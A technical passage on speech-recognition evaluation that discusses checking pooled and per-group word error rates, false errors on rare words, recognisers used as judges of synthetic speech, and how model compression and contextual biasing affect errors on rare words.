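The pooled WER is the average of the group WERs weighted by word share, so anyone with the shares can check a published breakdown by recombining the group WERs and comparing the result with the reported total. The tables in Le and colleagues' paper allow this check because they give all three rates and the word counts, and their LibriSpeech baseline has already passed it. Their recognisers date from 2021, so the error rates are a poor guide to current systems. The table below also includes the Whisper results from Liu and colleagues, who published exact word counts for LibriSpeech, with 5,761 rare words and 46,815 others in the cleaner test set.

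| Test and system | Listed share | U-WER | B-WER | Recombined | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, Whisper (Liu) | 11.0% | 1.94% | 9.86% | 2.81% | 2.81% |
| Voice assistant, baseline (Le) | 13.4% | 9.1% | 48.3% | 14.34% | 14.36% |
| Video, baseline (Le) | 1.5% | 16.5% | 27.2% | 16.66% | 16.08% |
| Video, older hybrid system (Le) | 1.5% | 17.3% | 16.6% | 17.29% | 16.75% |
| Video, final system (Le) | 1.5% | 16.2% | 15.7% | 16.19% | 15.58% |

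Le and colleagues rounded their group rates to one decimal place, so each rate could be off by up to 0.05 points, and the recombined figure could be off by about as much. The voice-assistant row agrees within that margin, and the Whisper row matches exactly.

The pooled WERs for the public Facebook videos don't match their group rates. The baseline's reported pooled WER of 16.08% is below both of its group rates, 16.5% and 27.2%. That is impossible if the groups divide up the same words and errors, because a weighted average can't be lower than everything it averages. The hybrid system's 16.75% lies between its group rates, so the mismatch appears only when the tester weights them by word count. The group with 98.5% of the words has a WER of 17.3%, which alone would put the pooled rate at about 17.0% or higher.

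For all seven systems in the video results, the reported pooled word error rate is 0.5 to 0.6 points below the rate recombined from the group scores. In a test of 2.0 million reference words, that is roughly 12,000 errors. The paper doesn't explain the gap. Moving insertions from one group to the other can't close it, because the total number of errors would stay the same. The pooled and group scores must therefore use different counts of errors or words. Different normalisation or counting some errors in both groups could cause this, but the published figures aren't enough to tell which is responsible.

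The gap hardly varies between systems, so their ranking on videos is probably correct. The group rates are less certain and aren't reliable to within half a point. Testers can run the check without the recordings, and running it on a new breakdown before publishing will catch most double counting and mismatched denominators.

Rearranging the weighted average for two groups also recovers a share that a paper leaves out:

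listed share = (pooled WER − U-WER) / (B-WER − U-WER)

Huber and Waibel (2025), in *Context Biasing for Pronunciation-Orthography Mismatch in Automatic Speech Recognition*, reported a B-WER of 82.8%, a U-WER of 6.4% and a pooled WER of 7.8%. The B-WER is high because, to test a way of correcting rare words, they kept only those that their recogniser had got wrong in at least two recordings. The formula gives a listed share of about 1.8%. They counted 379 occurrences of these words, which implies about 20,700 reference words in 2.24 hours of audio, or roughly 154 words a minute. This is an ordinary speaking rate, so the figures are consistent.

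### A lower total with more errors on listed words

In one of Le and colleagues' LibriSpeech comparisons, the pooled WER fell while the B-WER, the WER on listed words, rose. They started with a recogniser that already used a list of expected words and added a language model, a program that scores how plausible a sequence of words is. They had trained the language model on 810 million words of text, and it had no access to the list. On the cleaner test set, with 100 unspoken words added to each recording's list, the pooled WER fell from 2.81% to 2.28%, and the B-WER rose from 7.4% to 7.9%.

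The new version of the recogniser made about 30 more errors on the listed words and about 300 fewer on the others. It was slightly worse for someone who supplied the list because those words mattered.

The loss on listed words didn't hold up across the other tests. The table shows B-WER before and after the researchers added the language model:

| Unspoken words on the list | Cleaner test set | Harder test set |
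|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.4% → 7.9% | 17.7% → 18.7% |
| 500 | 8.1% → 8.2% | 19.1% → 19.6% |
| 1,000 | 8.5% → 8.4% | 20.5% → 20.2% |
| 2,000 | 8.9% → 8.6% | 21.8% → 20.9% |

B-WER rose with the shorter lists and fell with the longer ones. Le and colleagues call the effect on listed words neutral overall, and B-WER changed by less than 0.1 points on average across the eight comparisons. The pooled WER fell in all eight, by 0.5 to 1.9 points, so it could not show that the listed words had gained nothing overall.

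Le and colleagues then gave the language model access to the list as well. With 100 unspoken words on the list, the pooled WER on the cleaner set fell again, from 2.28% to 1.98%, and B-WER fell from 7.9% to 5.7%. This drop in pooled WER was smaller than the first, but only the second change reduced errors on the listed words.

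## Checking that a counted error is a real error

Scoring programs count every mismatch between the output and the reference as an error, even when the output uses an acceptable spelling or the reference is wrong. A few such false errors can distort the rate for a small group. In the invented test from the first section, version 2 made 21 more errors than version 1 on 700 rare words. If the speakers mention a patient called Mateo 21 times and only version 2 writes "Matteo", that one name accounts for all 21 extra errors.

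### Why rare words attract false errors

Names often have several spellings, and the audio seldom shows which is right, whereas common words have one settled spelling that transcribers know. Normalising software can convert British spellings to American ones because a programmer can list them in advance, but nobody has a complete list for names. Artificial Analysis' *AA-WER v2.0* (2026), a benchmark of commercial recognisers, added pairs such as "Mateo" and "Matteo" for the names in its own recordings.

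Loanwords and compounds cause similar trouble, as *Vimarsha* (2026) describes for Indian languages. In *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages* (2026), transcribers corrected a recogniser's output but kept any spelling they considered valid. On average, WER was 20.4 points lower against these corrected texts than against the original transcripts. Spelling doesn't explain all of that gap, because some original transcripts had mistakes, some audio was ambiguous, and people editing a finished text probably overlook some real errors. English spelling is more settled, but writing "air bag" for "airbag" still counts as a substitution and an insertion.

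Numbers cause false errors when the reference has digits and the system's transcript has words, or the reverse. *Beyond Word Error Rate* scored numbers as written, because dictation users see them that way. When the scripts gave a number in digits, OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe wrote it in words 45% of the time, such as "seven" for "7". Changes of number format made up at least 16.1% of the model's English errors. A program may also count a number such as "1405" as a rare word if its frequency list has no entry for it.

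Mistakes in the reference transcript can affect any word. One European Parliament transcript that Artificial Analysis corrected had "third counties" where the speaker said "third countries". A typing mistake such as "Firday" is worse for a breakdown by frequency. The misspelling isn't on any frequency list, so it is counted as a rare word, and a recogniser that correctly writes "Friday" gets a rare-word error.

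In scripted tests, the speaker may not have said the word in the reference. In the dictation study, script and speech differed in 4.2% of the words, and an unfamiliar name is a likely place for a speaker to stumble. Artificial Analysis let its speakers edit each transcript to match what they had said, and its staff then checked every transcript.

Correcting the references can change the pooled WER by several points. When Artificial Analysis corrected two public test sets, the average WER fell by 3.5 points on parliamentary speeches and 5.6 points on company earnings calls. Corrections can also change how systems rank. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (Faria, Janin and colleagues, 2022) reports a WER of 8.25% for Amazon's recogniser and 8.62% for Microsoft's with the official scoring files. After a linguist corrected the references and the researchers changed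 some scoring rules, Amazon's WER was 5.01% and Microsoft's was 4.50%.

Most of the linguist's corrections concerned contractions such as "I'm", which the official files always expanded to "I am". These corrections mainly lower the error rate on common words, so the pooled WER on a carefully corrected test set may still include many false errors on names.

### A checking routine

A tester can check the rare-word errors in four steps:

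1. List every rare-word error from every version under comparison, with the reference word, the output and the place in the recording.
2. Accept documented spelling variants, and apply them to all versions.
3. Listen again to a random sample of the remaining errors.
4. Report the rate before and after the corrections.

Sorting the list by reference word shows whether one name, such as Mateo, causes many of the errors. Comparing the outputs of several recognisers also helps. Sedukhin and Kostin (2026), in *asr_eval*, displayed them side by side for 92 Russian recordings and found misspellings in the references and valid wordings that the annotator had left out. In a German example from *ASR in German* (2022), every recogniser wrote "warten" ("wait") where the reference had "warteten" ("waited"), and a new human transcript showed that the recognisers were right. However, recognisers can make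 the same mistake, so their agreement is only a reason to listen to the recording.

For the second step, the tester needs evidence from outside the recogniser's output, such as a dictionary, a company's website or established usage. *Vimarsha* collected candidate spellings from several recognisers, and people then approved, removed or added variants, using web searches as evidence of usage. Collecting candidates from only one recogniser would favour it. Together AI's street-name test also uses a list of accepted spellings.

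Some transcriptions that closely resemble the correct word are still real errors. Huber and Waibel's recogniser wrote "Lottia", a genus of sea snails, as "Lodea" in one recording and "Latia" in another, and neither is a spelling of that name. Writing "Matteo" for "Mateo" may be acceptable in a podcast transcript, but it is an error if a clinic supplied the recogniser with its patients' names, because the correct spelling was available.

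Scoring software can accept alternatives at a single point in the reference, so the tester doesn't have to replace the word everywhere. The alternatives may have different lengths, which changes the denominator of the word error rate. *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts* (McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues, 2024) accepted wording from either of two human transcripts, and as a result systems had different numbers of reference words. For rare words, it is simpler to keep the original count and treat a split compound as correct.

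The third step catches mistakes that no spelling list covers. The listener should write down the word before seeing either text, since people tend to hear what they have just read. Luo and Wan (2026), in *ASR-Roundtrip Evaluation Can Mask Context- and Convention-Dependent Reading Errors*, had reviewers judge the audio before they looked at any recogniser's transcript. The sample should also include some words that the program scored as correct. If it includes only counted errors, the check can only lower the error rate, but corrected references sometimes raise it. The WER of Google's Chirp 2 rose by 1.4 points after Artificial Analysis corrected the parliamentary transcripts.

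Suppose version 2 has 196 counted errors on 700 rare words, a WER of 28.0%. Accepting "Matteo" removes 21 of them and lowers the WER to 25.0%. The listener then checks 50 of the remaining 175 and finds that five are false. If a tenth of all 175 are false, the WER is about 22.5%, though with such a small sample it could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 24%. The tester should report all three WERs for both versions.

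The same routine has to cover both versions because false errors don't always cancel out in a comparison. Sedukhin and Kostin found that a recogniser often adapts to the spelling habits of the dataset it trains on. If the test set shares those habits, the recogniser's WER falls, though it may not recognise speech any better. False errors can also raise WER more for some speakers than for others. In *Learnings from curating a trustworthy, well-annotated, and useful dataset* (2024), correcting the transcripts lowered WER by 0.2 to 4.5 points for seven of nine speakers with Down syndrome.

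### Rare words that recognisers miss in human speech

Developers of speech synthesisers (programs that read text aloud) usually check the output with a speech recogniser, because listening takes time. They compare the recogniser's transcript with the text the synthesiser was supposed to read. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the recogniser's own errors then count against the synthesiser. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Verifier's Floor*, measured how much this matters for rare words.

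They took 500 LibriSpeech sentences and 200 recordings from FLEURS, a collection of read sentences with more names and numbers. For every sentence they had a human recording and several synthetic ones. Three recognisers from different families, Whisper, wav2vec 2.0 and OWSM, transcribed all of them. OWSM was the judge under study, and the other two were used to check it. They ignored insertions, so the figures are miss rates, and accepted spacing differences such as "any thing" for "anything".

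On the human recordings, the miss rates were:

| Word frequency (Zipf score) | LibriSpeech: OWSM | LibriSpeech: all three | FLEURS: OWSM | FLEURS: all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very rare (below 2.5) | 32.9% | 21.6% | 66.7% | 41.7% |
| Rare (2.5–3.5) | 8.9% | 4.3% | 27.0% | 11.9% |
| Medium (3.5–4.5) | 4.7% | 1.4% | 7.8% | 3.2% |
| Common (4.5 and above) | 1.5% | 0.5% | 3.2% | 1.3% |

A word with a Zipf score of 2.5 occurs about once per three million words. The FLEURS figures for very rare words are rough because that group has only 60 words, compared with 380 in LibriSpeech. Whisper missed 31.8% of the very rare LibriSpeech words and wav2vec 2.0 missed 30.3%, both little better than OWSM.

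For just over half of the words that OWSM missed, at least one of the other two recognisers got the word right. This suggests that the audio for those words was usually clear enough, although a recogniser can also guess a word from its context. All three may have missed the rest because of unclear speech, shared weaknesses or dialect spellings such as "hisself", which recognisers tend to write as "himself".

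### What cross-checking changes

Borodin and colleagues then tested two synthesisers. F5-TTS read each LibriSpeech sentence eight times and each FLEURS sentence four times, and Kokoro read the LibriSpeech sentences in four voices. In the standard estimate, a word counts as a synthesis error if OWSM misses it in every synthetic reading. In the cross-checked estimate, it counts only if all three recognisers miss it in every reading. Both estimates leave out words that every recogniser missed in the human recording.

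| Synthesiser and sentences | All words, standard | All words, cross-checked | Very rare, standard | Very rare, cross-checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F5-TTS, LibriSpeech | 0.63% | 0.22% | 10.1% | 3.4% |
| Kokoro, LibriSpeech | 0.72% | 0.22% | 13.4% | 4.7% |
| F5-TTS, FLEURS | 1.52% | 0.46% | 31.4% | 11.4% |

Cross-checking cut the apparent error rate to about a third. Some of that drop comes from the method, which gives each word three times as many chances to pass. But even for the single reading OWSM would have ranked best, the cross-checked rate was only about half the standard rate.

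Very rare words remained the hardest. On LibriSpeech, F5-TTS had cross-checked errors on 10 of 298 very rare words and on none of 7,889 common ones. Much of the apparent rare-word problem therefore came from the judge, but some probably came from the synthesisers.

The evidence for that remainder is thin. Only 64 cross-checked errors were left across the three sets. In 35 of them, the transcripts suggested a wrong pronunciation, such as "fuby" for "Phoebe". The other 29 were spelling variants such as "Bessie" for "Bessy", words that sound alike such as "buoy" and "boy", or flaws in the text. Borodin and colleagues had prepared a listening test but not yet run it, so errors were classed as real from recogniser output alone. The recordings are all read English, and two of the three recognisers had been trained on LibriSpeech.

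Whether the "buoy" error is real also depends on the kind of system being tested. A synthesiser that says "buoy" like "boy" has pronounced it correctly for many British listeners, but a recogniser that writes "boy" for "buoy" has got the word wrong.

### Why dropping the missed words is a mistake

An easier correction needs only one recogniser. The tester runs it on the human recordings and drops every word it misses there, on the grounds that the recogniser can't judge those words. For F5-TTS on LibriSpeech, this gave an error rate of 0.30%, close to the 0.22% from cross-checking.

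Borodin and colleagues found that the similar totals hid different errors. They used Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 to judge the words OWSM had missed in human speech. F5-TTS made errors on 3.9% of those words, against 0.2% of the words OWSM had recognised, and Kokoro showed nearly the same contrast. The words a recogniser gets wrong tend to be words a synthesiser gets wrong too, so dropping them removes a large share of the real errors. Part of the contrast may come from the two checking recognisers, which are also less accurate on those words.

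The correction also leaves false errors in the count. Whisper or wav2vec 2.0 recognised the word in at least one synthetic reading for 16 of the 30 F5-TTS errors that remained, and for 23 of the 36 Kokoro errors. In one of these cases, OWSM recognised "Tessa" in the human recording but wrote "tess" for the synthetic readings, which Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 transcribed correctly.

Deleting recordings or words from an ordinary recogniser test because an existing recogniser failed on them creates the same bias. The remaining test would be easier on the words the breakdown is meant to examine. The only good reasons to remove a word are that a listener finds the speaker didn't say it or that nobody could make it out.

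### When a recogniser is the judge

Any evaluation that scores speech with a recogniser is affected by that recogniser's errors on rare words, so the ranking of systems can depend on which recogniser the tester chose. Yu and Kang (2026), in *Best-of-N TTS Evaluation is Confounded by ASR Family Alignment*, had F5-TTS read each sentence three times and let a recogniser pick the best reading. When Whisper scored the results, picks by a Whisper-based recogniser had a WER of 1.88% and picks by wav2vec 2.0 had 1.99%. When a larger wav2vec 2.0 model scored the same audio, the order reversed, with 1.45% for the Whisper-based picks and 1.41% for the wav2vec 2.0 picks. The differences are small, but developers often choose between set-ups on margins of this size. Yu and Kang advise reporting the WER from at least two unrelated recogniser families.

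A judge can also hide errors by writing what the speaker should have said. Luo and Wan examined 110 synthetic readings of Chinese news items chosen as likely to go wrong. Listeners found errors in 55 readings, and for 46 of those at least one recogniser set-up still wrote the expected text. In a snooker report, for example, the synthesiser read the score "13-11" as a range, from 13 to 11, but the transcript still showed a score. How often this happens depends heavily on the judge. Across 97 such recordings from two synthesisers, Qwen3-ASR wrote the expected text for 40 and Paraformer for two. Because Luo and Wan chose risky items, these counts don't show how often judges hide errors in ordinary speech.

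Using a recogniser to make the reference transcript also hides errors. *Too Good to Be True* (2026), a study of software that removes noise from speech, considers running a recogniser on the clean recording when no human transcript exists. If the recogniser writes "oak a for" instead of "Okafor" for both the clean and the processed recording, the transcripts match and the score shows no error.

Tests of recognisers on synthetic speech, such as the keyword test by Taguchi and colleagues, have the reverse problem, because a name that the synthesiser mispronounces can be counted as the recogniser's error. The cross-checked rates suggest that synthesisers mispronounce a few per cent of very rare words even with several attempts, and probably more with one. Before using synthetic recordings to compare rare-word error rates, a tester should have someone listen to the rare words in them.

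## Comparing two versions of a system

Teams often use error rates to decide whether a smaller or newer recogniser can replace the one they have. Suppose a team wants to run Whisper-large on an ordinary computer instead of a data-centre chip. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the model took 22 seconds to transcribe 11 seconds of audio on eight processor threads when it stored each weight in 16 bits. With 4 bits, it took 9.5 seconds and used less than half the memory. On LibriSpeech's harder test set, a 4-bit version had a pooled WER of 4.28%, against 4.21% for the original. The 0.07-point increase looks negligible, but the team doesn't yet know whether errors on rare words rose by more.

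### Pairing the errors

Both versions should transcribe the same recordings, because a new set of speakers or names can move the WER more than a new version does. The comparison then takes five steps:

1. Run both versions on the same audio with the same settings, including any list of expected words.
2. Score both transcripts against the same references, with the same normalising rules and word groups.
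3. For every reference word, record whether each version got it right.
4. Put the change in the pooled WER next to the change in each group's WER.
5. Read through the words that only the new version got wrong.

Two separate error rates can't supply the information in step 3. In the invented test from the first section, version 1 made 175 errors on 700 rare words and version 2 made 196. If none of these errors were insertions, the pairs could look like this:

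| | Version 2 right | Version 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 right | 469 | 56 |
| Version 1 wrong | 35 | 140 |

Version 2 fixed 35 words and broke 56. If it had fixed none and broken 21, the total number of errors would have been the same, but the increase would be much harder to attribute to chance because every change would have been for the worse. Inserted words have no reference word to be paired with, so the tester has to compare insertion counts recording by recording.

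Reference transcripts can favour one version. In *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context*, a volunteer made the references by correcting machine drafts of interviews on old cassettes. OpenAI's gpt-4o-transcribe had a lower WER than Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash by a median of 18.8 points on the cassette sides whose drafts came from the OpenAI model, and by 12.8 points on those whose drafts came from Gemini. The two groups of recordings may have differed in other ways, but if a team's references began as the old version's output, the old version's measured WER may be too low.

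Some recognisers also return different text when run twice on the same audio. The cassette study mainly compared transcripts made with and without background information in the prompt. When the researchers repeated the transcription, the results varied more between runs than between the two conditions. A small difference between versions of such a system means little until the team has run each version several times.

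A few recordings can account for most of a change in pooled WER. Adding background information lowered Gemini's pooled WER by 9.5 points, but the median cassette side improved by only 0.4 points. Most of the pooled gain came from recordings for which Gemini had been producing far too much text, including one whose WER fell from 410% to 140%. Testers can spot this by checking the change in WER for each recording.

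### Why compression can cost rare words more

Each layer of a recogniser multiplies its input by a large table of numbers called weights. After quantisation to 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 values, so most weights change slightly, and so does the output of every layer.

The simplest method rounds each weight to the nearest available value. Better methods, such as GPTQ, first run a small sample of speech through the original model (128 recordings in the tests by Wang and colleagues). They then choose the rounded weights that keep each layer's output closest to the original, on average over the sample.

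The average counts every position in the sample equally, and words below a Zipf score of 3 fill only about 7% of the positions. The algebra that splits the pooled WER into groups also splits this average:

average change = 0.93 × (change at common words) + 0.07 × (change at rare words)

Here "change" means the squared difference between the original output and the compressed one, averaged over the positions in that group. Suppose one way of rounding lowers the change at common words by 1 unit and raises it at rare words by 10. The first effect lowers the overall average by 0.93 and the second raises it by 0.70, so the method selects this rounding. It would still do so if the change at rare words rose by up to 13 units for each unit removed at common ones.

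A team that then checks the compressed system with pooled WER gives rare words about the same small weight as the compression method did. The method can lose accuracy on those words with little penalty, and the pooled WER barely rises.

The algebra shows that rare words get little protection, but not that they need more. Wang and colleagues suggest that rare words are fragile because a small shift in the weights is more likely to make the model output a different word. They used rarity as a proxy for this fragility and didn't measure it directly.

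They tested a rival explanation, that existing methods don't minimise the average well enough. OmniQuant, another compression method, improves its rounding over many passes, so they ran it for more and more passes on Whisper-base. Their measure of the remaining difference in the layers' outputs fell from 0.94 to 0.67. The pooled WER levelled off, while the rare-word WER did not improve and sometimes got worse. This is one small model, but the result suggests that the problem is what the method minimises, and that more passes won't fix it.

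### How large the losses are

Across the compression methods Wang and colleagues tried, 4-bit weights raised WER by clearly more points on rare words than on common words. The table shows the effect of GPTQ on their six larger models, tested on LibriSpeech's harder test set. Each arrow runs from the 16-bit original to the 4-bit version.

| Model | Pooled WER | Rare-word WER | Pooled rise (points) | Rare-word rise (points) |
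|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-small | 7.99% → 8.33% | 45.85% → 47.42% | 0.34 | 1.57 |
| Whisper-medium | 6.57% → 6.70% | 40.26% → 41.16% | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| Whisper-large | 4.21% → 4.28% | 29.14% → 29.14% | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-ASR, 0.6 billion weights | 5.12% → 5.92% | 37.43% → 41.14% | 0.80 | 3.71 |
| Qwen3-ASR, 1.7 billion weights | 4.09% → 4.34% | 31.18% → 34.07% | 0.25 | 2.89 |
| Voxtral, 3 billion weights | 5.36% → 5.62% | 35.02% → 36.05% | 0.26 | 1.03 |

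The larger Qwen3-ASR model is the clearest example of how pooled WER can hide rare-word errors. If rare words make up 7% of this test set, as they did in the sample used for compression, they account for about 0.20 points of the 0.25-point rise in pooled WER. WER on common words would then have risen by only about 0.05 points, compared with almost 3 points on rare words.

In four of the six models, however, compression raised the pooled WER by a larger proportion than the rare-word WER, so errors on common words grew by a larger factor than errors on rare ones. For the smaller Qwen3-ASR model, the pooled WER rose by 16% of its original value and the rare-word WER by 10%. The other three models were Whisper-small, Whisper-large and Voxtral. Rare words start with a much higher error rate, so even a modest proportional increase adds many points. People who dictate surnames will still see more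 of them transcribed wrongly, but these figures are weak evidence that compression affects rare words disproportionately.

Compressing a model can improve its pooled WER while making rare-word errors worse. On the professional speech in PROFASR-BENCH, the 16-bit Whisper-base had a pooled WER of 13.22% and a rare-word WER of 52.38%, while a 4-bit version had 12.92% and 54.18%. On ContextASR-Bench, the pooled WER also fell, from 45.74% to 45.32%, while the rare-word WER rose from 67.54% to 68.70%. Wang and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures, so the small pooled gains may be due to chance. In both cases, the 4-bit version came from TARQ, a method they designed to protect rare words.

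A pooled comparison can also pick the wrong compression method. Wang and colleagues averaged results over six test sets for eight models, and compared four existing methods: GPTQ, AWQ, OmniQuant and GenPTQ, which varies the number of bits from layer to layer. In four of the eight models, the method with the lowest pooled WER also had the lowest rare-word WER. In the other four, choosing by pooled WER cost between 0.1 and 2.3 points on rare words:

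| Model | Lowest pooled WER | Its rare-word WER | Lowest rare-word WER | Its pooled WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-base | GPTQ, 9.48% | 47.57% | OmniQuant, 45.27% | 10.52% |
| Whisper-medium | GPTQ, 6.52% | 35.21% | GenPTQ, 33.49% | 6.69% |
| Qwen3-ASR, 1.7 billion weights | AWQ, 5.91% | 26.65% | OmniQuant, 25.94% | 6.11% |
| Voxtral | GPTQ, 7.16% | 27.09% | GenPTQ, 26.96% | 7.38% |

The Voxtral difference is too small to matter. For Whisper-base, one version is about one point better on pooled WER and the other is about two points better on rare words, so the better choice depends on what the transcripts are for.

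Even the team with Whisper-large has to choose its quantization method carefully. AWQ and GPTQ had nearly the same average pooled WER, at 6.04% and 6.07%, but their rare-word error rates were 30.47% and 29.23%, compared with 29.03% for the original model. GPTQ therefore gives the team a smaller model with a rare-word error rate only 0.20 percentage points higher, while AWQ raises it by 1.44.

### Giving rare words more weight

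TARQ changes the average that the compression method minimises. For each layer, it multiplies the rare-word part by the number that makes the rare and common parts equally large. If both kinds of word produced signals of the same strength, this number would be about 13. The program needs a word-frequency list to tell which positions are rare, but it doesn't need labelled names. A second step corrects for the errors that build up because each layer receives input already distorted by the earlier layers.

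Averaged over the six test sets, TARQ had the lowest pooled WER among the 4-bit versions of all eight models, tying with GenPTQ on Whisper-large. It had the lowest rare-word WER for six of them, and GenPTQ was slightly better on Whisper-medium and Voxtral. These are rare-word WERs for the six larger models:

| Model | 16-bit original | GPTQ | TARQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-small | 38.45% | 38.87% | 36.03% |
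| Whisper-medium | 32.89% | 35.21% | 34.28% |
| Whisper-large | 29.03% | 29.23% | 29.07% |
| Qwen3-ASR, 0.6 billion weights | 30.48% | 34.11% | 32.78% |
| Qwen3-ASR, 1.7 billion weights | 24.20% | 26.57% | 25.10% |
| Voxtral | 25.17% | 27.09% | 27.04% |

TARQ undid over half of GPTQ's damage to the larger Qwen3-ASR model, about a third for the smaller one and almost none for Voxtral. Its biggest gains over GPTQ were 4.1 points on Whisper-tiny and 3.6 on Whisper-base, the two smallest models. Oddly, the compressed Whisper-small beat the original on rare words by 2.4 points, which Wang and colleagues don't explain.

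Their control experiments leave some doubt about why the method works. On Whisper-base, they gave extra weight to rare words, to an equal number of random words, or to common words, and applied the second correction step each time. The rare-word WER fell from 47.57% under GPTQ to 43.96%, 45.28% and 44.72% respectively, so most of the gain didn't depend on which words got the extra weight. The choice of words mattered on the smaller Qwen3-ASR model, where favouring rare words lowered the rare-word WER by 1.3 points and favouring common words raised it by 1.8.

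The size of the extra weight matters for that model too. With a quarter, twice or four times the standard weight on rare words, its rare-word WER was between 35.5% and 36.0%, worse than GPTQ's 34.11%.

Individual errors are also worth reading, as in step 5. In one short LibriSpeech sentence, "I understand Bartley, I was wrong", TARQ's version of Whisper-base wrote "partly" for "Bartley", while the original model and all the other compressed versions got it right. "Partly" is an ordinary word in a plausible sentence, so a reader might never notice the mistake. The paper also lists "globalisation" among the rare words that TARQ saved, but the competing versions wrote "globalization", a difference that the spelling checks described in the previous section would remove.

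Rare-word errors depend on the sample recordings used in compression as well as the method. Wang and colleagues compressed four of the models with six samples, some chosen because they were full of rare words. The average rare-word WER varied by 6.0 points for AWQ, 2.5 for GPTQ, 0.8 for OmniQuant and 0.6 for TARQ. A good result for "GPTQ at 4 bits" doesn't carry over to another team's build, so each team has to test the file it means to ship.

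### Compression that kept the less frequent words

Other studies of compression found smaller losses, or losses in different places. In *Neural Language Model Pruning for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Emili, Fraga-Silva and colleagues (2023) pruned the language model that helps Apple's recogniser choose between possible transcripts, removing the weights that mattered least to its predictions. They cut the language model from 20 million weights to 10 million and left the recogniser's own 102 million unchanged. The WER went from 3.47% to 3.48% on dictation and from 4.24% to 4.21% on voice-assistant requests.

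They then sorted the test words into four equal bands by frequency and, in each band, compared the pruned model with a 10-million-weight model they had trained from scratch. In the least frequent band, the pruned model's WER was lower in relative terms by 1.2% on dictation and 1.9% on voice-assistant requests. In the next band, it was lower by 2.6% and 2.0%. They concluded that pruned models keep their accuracy on less frequent data.

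The result is encouraging, but it doesn't address the team's question. The breakdown has no column for the original 20-million-weight model, so it shows that pruning is a better way to get a small language model than training one, but not that rare words were unharmed. The least frequent band is also broad, with a quarter of all the words, compared with about 7% in Wang and colleagues' rare group. The possible damage was limited too, since the WER with no language model at all was only 3.77% on dictation and 4.47% on voice-assistant requests.

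In an earlier Apple study, *Error-Driven Pruning of Language Models for Virtual Assistants*, Gondala, Verwimp and colleagues (2021) found that a pooled figure hid a good deal. They pruned an older type of language model, which stores the likelihood of short word sequences. Ordinary pruning removes the sequences that least affect predictions across the training text, including sequences from rarely asked questions such as "who is Phil Bengtson". The researchers tried protecting a list of such sequences.

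| Language model | General requests | Sports requests | Synthetic requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pruning, 22 million sequences | 4.13% | 4.72% | 15.07% |
| Ordinary pruning, 71 million sequences | 4.08% | 4.47% | 14.42% |
| Protected list, 71 million sequences | 4.13% | 4.32% | 13.89% |

A team choosing between the two larger models by their results on general requests would pick the one with ordinary pruning, which is worse on both the synthetic and the sports requests. The synthetic requests favour the protected list because they came from the same templates as the protected sequences. The protected list's advantage was smaller on the sports requests, which came from real users.

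Splitting the general test by word frequency might not have shown this difference, because that test samples ordinary use and contains mostly frequent requests. Gondala and colleagues needed separate recordings to see the difference. A team whose test set has few rare words also needs separate recordings, because no breakdown of the existing set can make up for the missing words.

The damage from compression can also show up in noisy recordings. In *On the Impact of Quantization and Pruning of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, Pimentel, Guimarães and colleagues (2023) stored wav2vec 2.0 in 8 bits per weight instead of 32, which cut its size from 1,262 to 355 megabytes and raised the WER on clean LibriSpeech recordings from 3.2% to 3.3%. They also removed 30% of the weights from two versions of the model, the original and one trained on more varied speech. The WERs were 5.7% and 3.3%, respectively,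 on clean audio, and 62.2% and 25.5% in an echoing room with noise as loud as the speaker. They didn't split the results by word frequency, but the paired comparison works for recording conditions as it does for words. A team that tests only on clean speech learns little about how well a system will work in a car.

Text models give some idea of how far compression can go before rare words suffer. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested language models on the same words before and after compression, with common words as a control. In one 4-bit format, none of the models with a billion or more weights showed clear damage. Some of these models lost several per cent in more aggressive 4-bit and 3-bit formats. At 2 bits, one model could no longer define "dirge" but still used the word fluently in every test sentence. A recogniser only has to write the word, so this kind of damage might not show in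 its WER. The findings also may not carry over to speech.

### Changes meant to help rare words

When a team compresses a model, the tester has to check whether errors on rare words have increased. Contextual biasing is supposed to reduce those errors, so the tester has to look for losses on other words. The pooled WER is a poor guide in both cases. In *Contextual Biasing for ASR in Speech LLM with Common Word Cues* (2026), recognition of the listed words improved a lot, while the pooled WER changed much less.

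Huber and Waibel published a broader comparison in August 2026. They compared Whisper, fitted with either of two add-ons that accept a word list, with three speech language models that take the list in a written prompt: Qwen3-ASR, Qwen3-Omni and VibeVoice-ASR. The table gives results on their largest test set, 47.8 hours of YouTube speech, with no list and with a list of the rare words in the recording plus 250 that weren't in the recording. Add-on B is the one that made the false insertions on earnings calls described earlier.

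| System | List | B-WER (listed words) | U-WER (other words) | Pooled WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper with add-on B | None | 48.07% | 4.95% | 5.79% |
| | Right words + 250 | 6.69% | 4.93% | 4.96% |
| Qwen3-ASR | None | 56.80% | 5.70% | 6.69% |
| | Right words + 250 | 48.32% | 5.99% | 6.81% |
| Qwen3-Omni | None | 51.57% | 7.11% | 7.97% |
| | Right words + 250 | 26.98% | 7.58% | 7.96% |
| VibeVoice-ASR | None | 60.19% | 8.63% | 9.63% |
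| | Right words + 250 | 27.92% | 7.89% | 8.28% |

For Qwen3-Omni, the list halved the error rate on listed words but left the pooled WER unchanged. Listed words make up about 2% of this test set, so a half-point rise in the error rate on the other 98% cancelled the gain. For Qwen3-ASR, the pooled WER got slightly worse even though the error rate on listed words fell by 8.5 points. Whisper with add-on B improved on listed words without getting worse on the rest, so its pooled WER improved too.

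The speech language models looked far better when the list contained only words that the speaker said. With such lists, VibeVoice-ASR had the lowest B-WER of the five systems, at 4.17%, but the highest pooled WER, at 7.67%. Adding 250 irrelevant words raised its B-WER almost sevenfold and its pooled WER by 0.6 points. Products rarely have a short, perfect list, so the team should test with lists of the length and quality it expects to use.

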